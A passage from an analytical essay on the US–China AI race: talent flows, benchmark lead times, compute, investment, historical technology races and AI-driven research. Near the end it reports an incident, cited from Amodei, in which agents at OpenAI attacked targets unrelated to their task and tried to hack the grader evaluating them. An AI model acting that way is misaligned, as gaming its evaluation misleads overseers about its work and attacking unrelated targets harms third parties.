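If even part of the effect is real, the pattern of the 1930s has reversed, because a democracy trained these scientists and an autocracy now benefits from their knowledge and contacts. But the results may not apply to AI, because they vary so much by field. Chemists who returned did better than similar colleagues who stayed in America, while life scientists who returned did worse.

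### Foreigners in China

China has had much less success in attracting people from elsewhere, although over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants. In October 2026, a New York Times article, republished by The Straits Times as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), reported that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, only one had moved in the opposite direction.

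IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) misreported this figure as one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America. On that reading, Yang Zhilin would count among those who moved to China, but the actual figure includes him on neither side of the ratio.

The Carnegie study's ratio compares the number of people with Chinese first degrees working in the United States to the number with American first degrees working in China. Carnegie calls this a "balance of talent flows", which adds to the confusion, because the ratio compares stocks and doesn't measure how many people moved in 2025.

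Carnegie's sample probably includes about 1,200 Chinese-trained researchers in America, so a ratio of 30 to 1 implies only about 40 American-trained researchers in China. Some of those 40 may be Chinese citizens who went to college in America and then went home, so the number of Americans could be even smaller.

The ratio also partly reflects the size of the two countries' talent pools, since there are more than four times as many Chinese-trained authors as American-trained ones. Allowing for that, a Chinese-trained author is about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-trained author is to work in China. The unadjusted ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, so the imbalance is shrinking but still very large.

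Carnegie's "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States and "net loss" of 1,729 for China are also stocks. Each matches the number of people in the sample who work in the country minus the number who took their first degree there. These figures reflect decades of moves, so the American gain today could be much smaller.

### Why researchers move

Few researchers mention political freedom when they explain why they work where they do. The Economist spoke to young Chinese researchers who had recently gone home or moved back and forth. Some still thought America had the better research environment, and some complained of long hours at Chinese companies. But they said jobs, interesting work and being near their families mattered more.

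Interviews like these are weak evidence about freedom, because people living in China may not feel able to criticise the government. The timing of the changes is more useful. Academic freedom in China was still very low in 2025, so greater freedom cannot explain why the share of the country's graduates who stayed had risen from 37 to 69 percent in six years. Family ties cannot explain the rise either, because researchers were just as attached to their parents in 2019.

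Matt Sheehan, who worked on the first tracker, told KrASIA that five or ten years earlier, people had to go to the United States to do the best AI research, but that by 2025 China offered plenty of opportunities. Chinese technology companies had recruiting booths at NeurIPS, and Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, moved to Tencent.

Pay probably helps, but it seems less important. The Economist reports that one Chinese programme for attracting scientists offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan, about $100,000, plus research grants and help with housing. That is a good salary in China, but American AI companies can easily match it.

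U.S. visa rules also tightened in these years, and suspicion of Chinese scientists grew. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China. It is hard to separate the effect of these pressures from that of better opportunities in Chinese industry. The share of Chinese graduates staying in China rose most between 2019 and 2022, by about 20 percentage points, when the United States tightened visa rules for Chinese graduate students, the pandemic disrupted travel and Chinese AI companies were growing. China's own travel limits on AI researchers probably explain little of the rise, since they were first reported in 2025.

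Looking at researchers who were already in America helps to separate the two. Of these, 87 percent stayed, even though they faced the same suspicion and China's laboratories had become just as attractive to them. Most of the change was among people who had not yet left China, for whom visas matter most and a good job at home is the easiest alternative.

Freedom may still help explain why so many more people move to America than to China, but it is clearly not enough to attract researchers. Europe kept only 60 percent of its graduates in 2025, a smaller share than China kept. Two universities in Singapore, which scores poorly for academic freedom, entered Carnegie's top 20 institutions, while Oxford and ETH Zurich in Switzerland fell out of its ranking. The chance to do frontier work seems to be the strongest motive, but researchers need visas to act on it. Open entry is therefore the part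 of liberal institutions that matters most for attracting AI researchers, and also the part a government can withdraw most quickly.

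## How large the American lead in AI is and what accounts for it

At the end of 2026 American companies still had the best publicly available AI models, and the best Chinese models were probably three to eight months behind. That lead is far shorter than the American leads over the Soviet Union in weapons, which lasted at least three years. It's hard to tell how much of the AI lead comes from better science, because the United States also has far more chips and money.

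### The gap by several yardsticks

Some estimates measure the gap as a difference in test scores. Lynch's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model, from Anthropic, led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent.

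These percentages depend heavily on the test and its scale, and a small percentage gap can mean a large difference in capability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index of capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on this index. That gap is less than 5 percent of the record score of 174, but it is about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

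Lead time is easier to interpret. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now led with 368.

Other testers found longer gaps. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity, as does *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI has compared all Chinese models with American ones since 2023, and every model at the frontier in that period was American.

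| Source | Date | Chinese models | Skills | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best at each date | General | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

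Most of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with America. For now the two comparisons are nearly the same, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, so China led the United States in open-weight models by about three months.

A lead of a few months can matter a lot when a technology improves quickly. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model with a three-month lead can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long, and one with a seven-month lead about 3.4 times as long.

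### Why the true gap could be larger or smaller

The measured gap depends heavily on the date of measurement. When Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), it was 52 days behind by Raschka's method. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and 93 days by 3 December, although neither Kimi nor the model it had matched had changed. The gap therefore looks small on the day of a Chinese release and grows until the next one.

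Unreleased models add more uncertainty. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose an American company finishes a model four months before releasing it, while its Chinese rival waits only one month. If the public gap is three months, the real gap is six. If the Chinese company waits longer than the American one, the real gap is smaller than the public one. American companies can use an unreleased model for their own research, so the months before release could be the most important part of the lead.

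The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. I trust the private tests more because developers can tune a model to public questions or train on them by accident. But according to the same analysis, an open model can score below its true ability when the company hosting it runs it badly.

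Kimi K3, released in July 2026, compares unevenly with American models. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other things users see, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models at hacking. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Which result matters more depends on what the race is about.

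Chinese developers may also have learned directly from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. That is plausible, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so their outputs would contain little hacking skill to copy.

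Moonshot denies that distillation explains its progress. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports that the company credits changes to the model's design and training. 佘 also points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on K3 after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This counts against the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on copying, but a laboratory could still use outputs it had collected earlier or get around the new defences.

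If distillation helped a lot, test scores understate the American scientific edge, because Chinese laboratories would have needed longer to reach the same scores without it. But that would not make the American lead in the race any longer unless American companies could stop the copying. Spying similarly made the Soviet bomb less impressive as science without making it less useful as a weapon.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that American companies and the government moved in November to stop Chinese developers from using three things they had relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models. Parekh puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. Raschka's figure of three months is from a few days later,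 but would be too early to reflect the new restrictions.

### Chips and data centres

The largest measurable difference between the United States and China is in compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The United States also has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI.

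American policy accounts for part of this difference. The United States and its partners restrict sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them (Chan and Castillo, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*). China's main alternative is Huawei, which makes fewer and slower chips than the American company Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the two differences and conclude that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, use satellite images and public documents to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the compute of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

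Chinese companies have more compute than these figures show, because they rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts this rented compute at the equivalent of about 1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The world total was equivalent to 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. The forecast assumes that current US efforts to stop the renting will fail.

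China has plenty of electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's huge programme of new power plants could help narrow the gap. So far the shortage of chips seems to matter more, but power could become the main limit if Huawei's chip production grows.

The American advantage is also vulnerable because one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC began expanding its production in the United States in 2025, but a war or blockade around Taiwan would still cut off most of the supply. The United States would not lose its lead at once, because its existing data centres would keep running, but it could no longer extend that lead by buying more chips.

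The gap between American and Chinese models is surprisingly small given the difference in compute. The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the American stock grew at the same rate, it was at China's present level about 20 months ago (3.3^1.65 ≈ 7.2, the 72-to-10 ratio of American to Chinese compute). If compute were all that mattered, Chinese models would be about 20 months behind, not three to eight.

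This calculation is rough, because it ignores rented chips and treats a country's compute as if it all went into one model. Chinese laboratories also benefit from following American ones, since they can read published methods, learn from American products and perhaps distil American models. Even so, the figures make a large American advantage in research skill unlikely. Chinese researchers seem to get more out of each chip, either through better engineering or by building on work others have already done.

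### Money, customers and an early start

Investors put $285.9 billion into private American AI companies and projects in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones. Lynch warns that this comparison probably understates Chinese spending, because the Chinese government invests through "guidance funds", which put an estimated $912 billion into all industries between 2000 and 2023.

The guidance funds spent an average of about $38 billion a year, too little to close the gap unless they have grown enormously. Even if an average year's spending had all gone to AI, the Chinese total would have been about $50 billion, and the American total nearly six times that. The true ratio could be lower, because this estimate leaves out other Chinese support, such as cheap loans, land and power. The 23-fold figure clearly overstates the American lead in national effort, but the United States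 is still far ahead.

Money and compute partly overlap as causes of the American lead, because AI companies spend much of their money on chips. Export controls separate the two to some extent, since even a well-funded Chinese company cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips. More investment would therefore help it less than it would help an American rival.

Market size matters because a developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it has. A $10 billion training bill works out to $100 per customer if the model has 100 million customers, and $1,000 if it has 10 million. American companies sell to rich customers at home and in most of the world. Chinese companies also have a huge home market, but many of their customers have less to spend.

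The early American start reinforced these advantages by bringing in customers and investors. Export controls cannot explain that start, because the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month after years of work. The controls may explain why China has not caught up since.

### Free countries that trail China

Liberal institutions are not enough to put a country at the frontier of AI. Britain, Canada, Japan and the members of the European Union have free elections, secure property rights and open universities, and several of them now rank above the United States for liberal democracy. Yet China is the only country whose models regularly compete with the best American ones.

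| | Liberal institutions | Share of new AI compute since 2022 | Private AI investment in 2025 | Place in frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong, but weakening | 72% | $285.9 billion | First |
| China | Weak | About 10% | $12.4 billion, plus state funds | Second |
| Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan | Mostly strong | Part of the remaining 18% | Part of the remaining $46.4 billion | Behind China |

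This comparison is the best evidence that scale and capital matter more than liberal institutions in deciding who leads at the frontier. China ranked second for private investment, so each of the other countries received less than its $12.4 billion. Their science is not necessarily worse, since Stanford HAI finds that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head. But neither has produced a model that rivals China's best.

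Because a competitive AI programme has a high fixed cost, a country can have excellent researchers and still not compete. Suppose such a programme costs $20 billion a year and a country can devote 0.2 percent of its output to it. An economy of $20 trillion can then pay for two programmes, while an economy of $2 trillion, about the size of Canada's, can pay for only a fifth of one. The smaller country may be better at AI per head or per dollar and still have no frontier model.

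Canada and Britain did have a scientific edge. Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto built the image-recognition program that started the current boom in 2012. Google bought their company in 2013 and DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind still has its headquarters in London and does much of the work on Google's Gemini models, but these count as American, so the table understates the strength of British science. The purchases also show that American companies could buy the results of a scientific edge that other free countries had built.

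The European Union's lag is harder to explain by scale, since the EU has about 450 million people and an economy roughly as large as China's. But it has 27 governments, many languages and separate national capital markets, so it cannot easily put its money behind a few companies. Size seems to help only if a country can concentrate its resources. China can do this partly because the state directs investment, and the United States because its investors and technology companies are so large.

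The comparison refutes the idea that a free country will beat an unfree one regardless of their resources. It does not show that liberal institutions are useless, because all these countries are smaller, poorer or more divided than the United States, and nobody knows how an equally rich but unfree America would have done.

### Which advantages come from liberal institutions

Liberal institutions could still explain the American lead indirectly, if they produced the country's capital, alliances and skilled workforce.

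The availability of capital is fairly strongly connected to liberal institutions. Investors are more willing to risk billions on a new company when courts protect their shares and the government cannot seize it. But Europe and Japan also have secure property rights and attract much less AI investment, so the size of American capital markets and the habits of their investors must also matter. Investors also do not insist on liberal politics. The Chinese company Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. By July its market value was $65 billion, according to CAISI (2026), about 600 times its 2025 revenue.

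The export controls work partly because of America's alliances. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the United States needed Dutch cooperation to keep them out of China. Democracies may trust each other more easily in such arrangements, but they also cooperate because they fear the same rival, and during the Cold War the United States had many allies that were dictatorships. The controls themselves are not a product of openness, since they use state power to restrict trade, and a dictatorship in the same position could do the same.

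Taiwan's place in the supply chain also has mixed origins. The government was the largest investor in TSMC when Morris Chang founded it in February 1987, while Taiwan was still under martial law. Chang, who was born in China, had spent about 25 years at the American company Texas Instruments. An authoritarian government's programme therefore benefited from experience an immigrant had gained in a democracy.

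Of the sources of the American lead, immigration has the clearest connection to liberal institutions, since open entry is one and most NeurIPS authors working in the United States took their first degrees abroad. Liberal institutions did not give the country its population, its natural resources or the worldwide use of English. Its early start in AI came partly from independent funders and probably also from luck. OpenAI, for example, began in 2015 with private donations, when few investors wanted to pay for research on general AI.

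### Why two countries cannot settle the question

The United States and China differ in elections, academic freedom, wealth, investment, alliances, access to chips and much else. Any of these differences could explain the American lead, and a comparison of only two countries cannot show which ones do.

Counting models instead of countries adds little evidence. The American models that Epoch AI has recorded at the frontier since 2023 all benefited from the same chips, investors and early start, so they are closer to one observation than to dozens.

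Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that liberal institutions give a large advantage in AI. Assume the United States would have a 90 percent chance of being ahead if they do, and a 50 percent chance if they don't and the countries are otherwise equal. Seeing the United States ahead should then raise this person's confidence from 50 to 64 percent, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5) is about 0.64.

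But the United States also has seven times the compute and several times the money, so it would probably be ahead anyway. If the chance of that is 85 percent, seeing the American lead raises the person's confidence only to 51 percent. This second calculation gives too low a figure if liberal institutions produced much of the money and compute, because it then treats part of their effect as a rival explanation. The answer depends on how much of America's wealth and compute one credits to its institutions, which cannot be determined from the two countries' positions in AI.

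## Arguments for and against applying the history to AI

Two of the best-known calls for democracies to lead in AI make little use of the history of science. One is *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he expected Western laboratories to be "well ahead" by default, because they had much of the key talent and had made all the recent breakthroughs. He thought their better algorithms might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. But he thought China could compete by stealing the algorithms and building power plants and data centres faster.

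In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a strategy in which "a coalition of democracies seeks to gain a clear advantage" by scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to countries that support it. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024).

Neither man argues that free people do better AI research. If they thought freedom was enough to win, they would have less reason to call for export controls or tighter security. Writers such as Sankar do argue directly that freedom leads to victory.

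Amodei has since emphasized chips even more. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and names China as the country most likely to overtake the United States. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he says export controls have contributed greatly to the American lead. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted to slow AI development without giving up that lead.

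Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund. In a November 2026 letter to investors, he predicted that AI would progress as much in 2027 as in about three years at the 2024 pace, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might arrive in 2028. 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, reports that the fund's largest private investment is Anthropic, so both men have money at stake.

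His earlier forecasts have had mixed results. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), grades eight of them and finds one clearly wrong, the forecast that open models would fade. His expectation that the West would have a huge advantage in algorithms also looks doubtful, because Chinese models are only months behind even though China has much less compute.

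### Whether democracies will lead and whether they should

The record of past technology races bears on the forecast that democracies will lead in AI, but not on the claim that they should lead, which is a judgement about what a dictatorship would do with the most powerful AI.

Most of what Aschenbrenner and Amodei write about China supports the judgement. Both fear that AI surveillance and robot police could make a dictatorship permanent. Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and trusts "error correction, experimentation, competition, and adaption". Popper would probably have agreed. This is a reason to want free countries to win, but it does not show that they will.

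Many critics also focus on whether democracies should race. Tegmark calls the competition a "suicide race" that both sides would lose, because he expects companies to build AI as capable as humans before anyone knows how to control it. Current Affairs objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) argues that talk of a race with China protects technology companies from regulation. Even if all of these critics are right, the United States could still stay ahead.

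One criticism that does affect the forecast comes from Bauschard (2026), who asks in *The Race to What?* what a country is supposed to lead in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals, so anyone who predicts that open societies will lead has to say which kind of lead they mean. Bauschard also cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage, it might act first by moving against Taiwan or disrupting American AI development. Either action could end a lead, however good the leader's science was.

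Chinese leaders draw a different lesson from history. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to make full use of the "new whole-nation system" in developing AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua. The older "whole-nation system" is the kind of mobilisation that produced China's nuclear bomb and first satellite. Those successes show that the Chinese state can reach a goal other countries have already reached. They are weaker evidence about AI, where private companies such as DeepSeek have done some of the best Chinese work.

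### What past races add to even odds

The seven dated races between the United States and the Soviet Union should change a forecast very little. The United States won four and the Soviet Union three. A simple estimate starts from even odds, treats each race as one trial, and adds one to each side's count so that a few results don't produce an extreme figure. The estimated chance that the open society comes first in the next race is then (4 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2), or 56 percent. With so few trials, the 95 percent range runs from 24 to 84 percent.

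The races were not really independent, and the score depends on how one counts them:

| Way of counting | Open–closed score | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each race separately | 4–3 | 56% | 24–84% |
| Long-range missiles dated by entry into service | 5–2 | 67% | 35–91% |
| The three wins of the Soviet R-7 rocket as one | 4–1 | 71% | 36–96% |
| The whole rivalry as one American win | 1–0 | 67% | 16–99% |

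Every range includes 50 percent. The last row may give the most realistic picture of how much evidence there is, because the same two countries, and often the same laboratories, produced all seven results. Treating them as seven separate trials would overstate the evidence, since repeated results from one pair of countries are weak evidence about liberal institutions in general.

Adding other countries doesn't settle the matter. Counting the German uranium project as another win for the open side raises the first estimate from 56 to 60 percent. Also counting Germany's V-2 and nerve agents as two wins for the closed side lowers it to 50 percent.

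The calculation also estimates only who gets there first, not how long the lead lasts. The Soviet Union closed three of the four American leads within about five years and gave up on the fourth, the Moon landing. The same method gives a 33 percent chance that an American lead lasts longer than about five years, with a range of 5 to 72 percent. But a shorter lead might be enough in AI. Aschenbrenner gives two years as an example of a healthy lead, though that is still much longer than the current lead.

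The case for applying the history is stronger if AI resembles computing more than bombs. The Soviet Union fell years behind in computing, where progress came from many small improvements by competing companies. AI improves in much the same way. But China also has competing AI companies and paying customers, so the Soviet failure in computing is better evidence against central planning than against one-party rule.

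### Persecution, movement and ideology

The best-measured losses and gains from the 1930s began when a government drove scientists out. China, by contrast, is trying to keep its AI researchers, and most of those it trains now stay. In recent years the United States has done more to frighten away scientists who wanted to work there.

Researchers also have to be able to move. Many still can, but American visa rules and Chinese travel limits make it harder. Attracting researchers may also bring a less lasting advantage than it did in the 1930s. Aschenbrenner argues that the key algorithmic ideas could be explained in a one-hour call, and that Chinese laboratories already have the practical skills needed for large training runs. Polanyi thought that newcomers had to learn such skills from a master. The success of DeepSeek's largely home-trained staff suggests that Aschenbrenner is right about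 the skills. If he is also right about the ideas, one departing employee or spy could quickly pass on what a laboratory took years to discover.

Ideology ruined Soviet genetics, but the Chinese Communist Party has no rival theory of machine learning to impose. Aschenbrenner considers whether the Party might stifle AI as a threat to its rule, but he would not count on it. He is probably right, since the Party also wants the economic and military power AI could bring.

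### Publication and government pressure

Merton and Polanyi thought science advanced because researchers published their results. American AI companies now publish less than they used to. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. OpenAI withheld both from its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI companies disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 index added companies and questions, so not all of the fall reflects growing secrecy.

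Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, often with papers explaining the methods. This openness is partial, because they rarely release their training data, but it reverses the usual picture, in which open societies publish their work and closed ones hide it.

Secrecy may help the United States in the race, because American researchers can read DeepSeek's papers while Chinese researchers cannot read OpenAI's unpublished work. If it does, part of the American lead comes from limiting the free exchange that was supposed to produce it. Aschenbrenner wants to go further and lock down the laboratories, much as the Manhattan Project did.

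Secrecy works only if the laboratories can keep their secrets. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that a cybersecurity start-up broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. A large intelligence agency should be able to do at least as well, though the break-in does not prove that China has stolen anything. In the worst case, American researchers would lose the benefits of open publication while their rivals read the results anyway.

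The American government has also pressured AI companies. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August, a court in California had ruled that a similar designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

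This dispute concerns how the government may use a model, not what researchers may study. Anthropic could also fight the government in public and in court, and it won one of the two cases. Jack Ma had no such protection when he criticised China's regulators. But the designation shows that an elected government can also punish an AI company that resists it, and that the courts may not stop the punishment.

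In a second case, the government came closer to controlling research. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and let only a small team coordinating with the agency continue it (Digg, 2026, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*). The two companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

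The agency has reason to be cautious, since publishing a weakness could help attackers. American and British physicists also stopped publishing work on fission during the Second World War. But publication is least free where states care most about the results, so freedom to publish is a poor reason to expect an open society to win a strategic race.

### When AI does the research

The gains from the German émigrés depended on good researchers being scarce, and AI could greatly reduce that scarcity. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on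 ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it may be too high.

Estimates of how much this speeds up progress vary. 晓静 reports that the independent evaluator METR used Anthropic's data to estimate that, by October, the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks. AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. But in the same month Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its progress, though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The News International reported that in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

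AI can write most of the code without making research much faster, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half for coding and half for running experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding 10 times faster, the project takes 55 days, a speedup of 1.8 times. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the other 50 days depend on how quickly people can make decisions and how many chips they have for experiments.

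Automation would also make compute more valuable as a source of researchers. Suppose country A has 10,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 70,000 AI agents, while country B has 12,000 researchers and enough chips for 10,000 agents. Adding people and agents together gives a rough measure of each country's research capacity:

| Value of one agent, in human researchers | Country A | Country B | A's capacity relative to B's |
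|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 0.8 times |
| 0.1 | 17,000 | 13,000 | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 80,000 | 22,000 | 3.6 times |
| 10 | 710,000 | 112,000 | 6.3 times |

As the agents improve, the number of people matters less and country A's advantage approaches seven to one, the ratio of the two countries' chips. In reality, agents and experiments compete for the same chips, so the gain would be smaller. This shift favours the United States for now because it has far more compute, but it would favour a dictatorship just as much if the dictatorship had the chips.

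If AI speeds up research, a short lead could become more valuable. At 1.9 times the old pace, a three-month lead equals progress that would previously have taken 5.7 months. Amodei worries that the leader could use each generation of AI to build the next and become very hard to catch. But if Chinese laboratories get equally useful AI a few months later, their research speeds up too, and the lead in months may not grow.

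Theft could also end such a lead abruptly. Harjas argues that a stolen automated researcher would erase the American advantage. In the 1930s a country had to attract scientists one at a time, but a thief who copies a model's trained parameters can run as many copies as the available chips allow. China's chip shortage would limit its gains, so the theft probably wouldn't erase the advantage entirely while that shortage lasts.

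The advantage could shift again if AI speeds up physical construction. Aschenbrenner expects AI to help design chips and build factories from 2028, with robots doing more of the construction. A country's ability to build things would then matter more. He wrote in 2024 that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total.

### Why judgement and criticism might still matter

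Agents can pursue a bad idea much faster than people, so someone still has to choose the goals and decide which results to believe. The 88 percent figure from Google DeepMind suggests people still do much of this. But the share of research that Claude led at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, so human judgement may not stay scarce for long.

Independent criticism may matter for longer. Clear tests helped protect Soviet physicists because nobody could fake a nuclear explosion, but AI agents can try to cheat on tests of their work. Amodei describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated them. A laboratory that relied on such tests could wrongly think it was making progress.

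Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and he has committed Anthropic to doing so. This fits Popper's view that scientists can't be trusted to find their own mistakes. A closed state could allow technical criticism in secret, much as Stalin tolerated the physics he needed for the bomb, but it would find it harder to tolerate evaluators who told the public that a favoured laboratory's model was dangerous.

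Any advantage for open societies would then lie more in avoiding disasters than in moving faster, and it would help only if they used it. Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.
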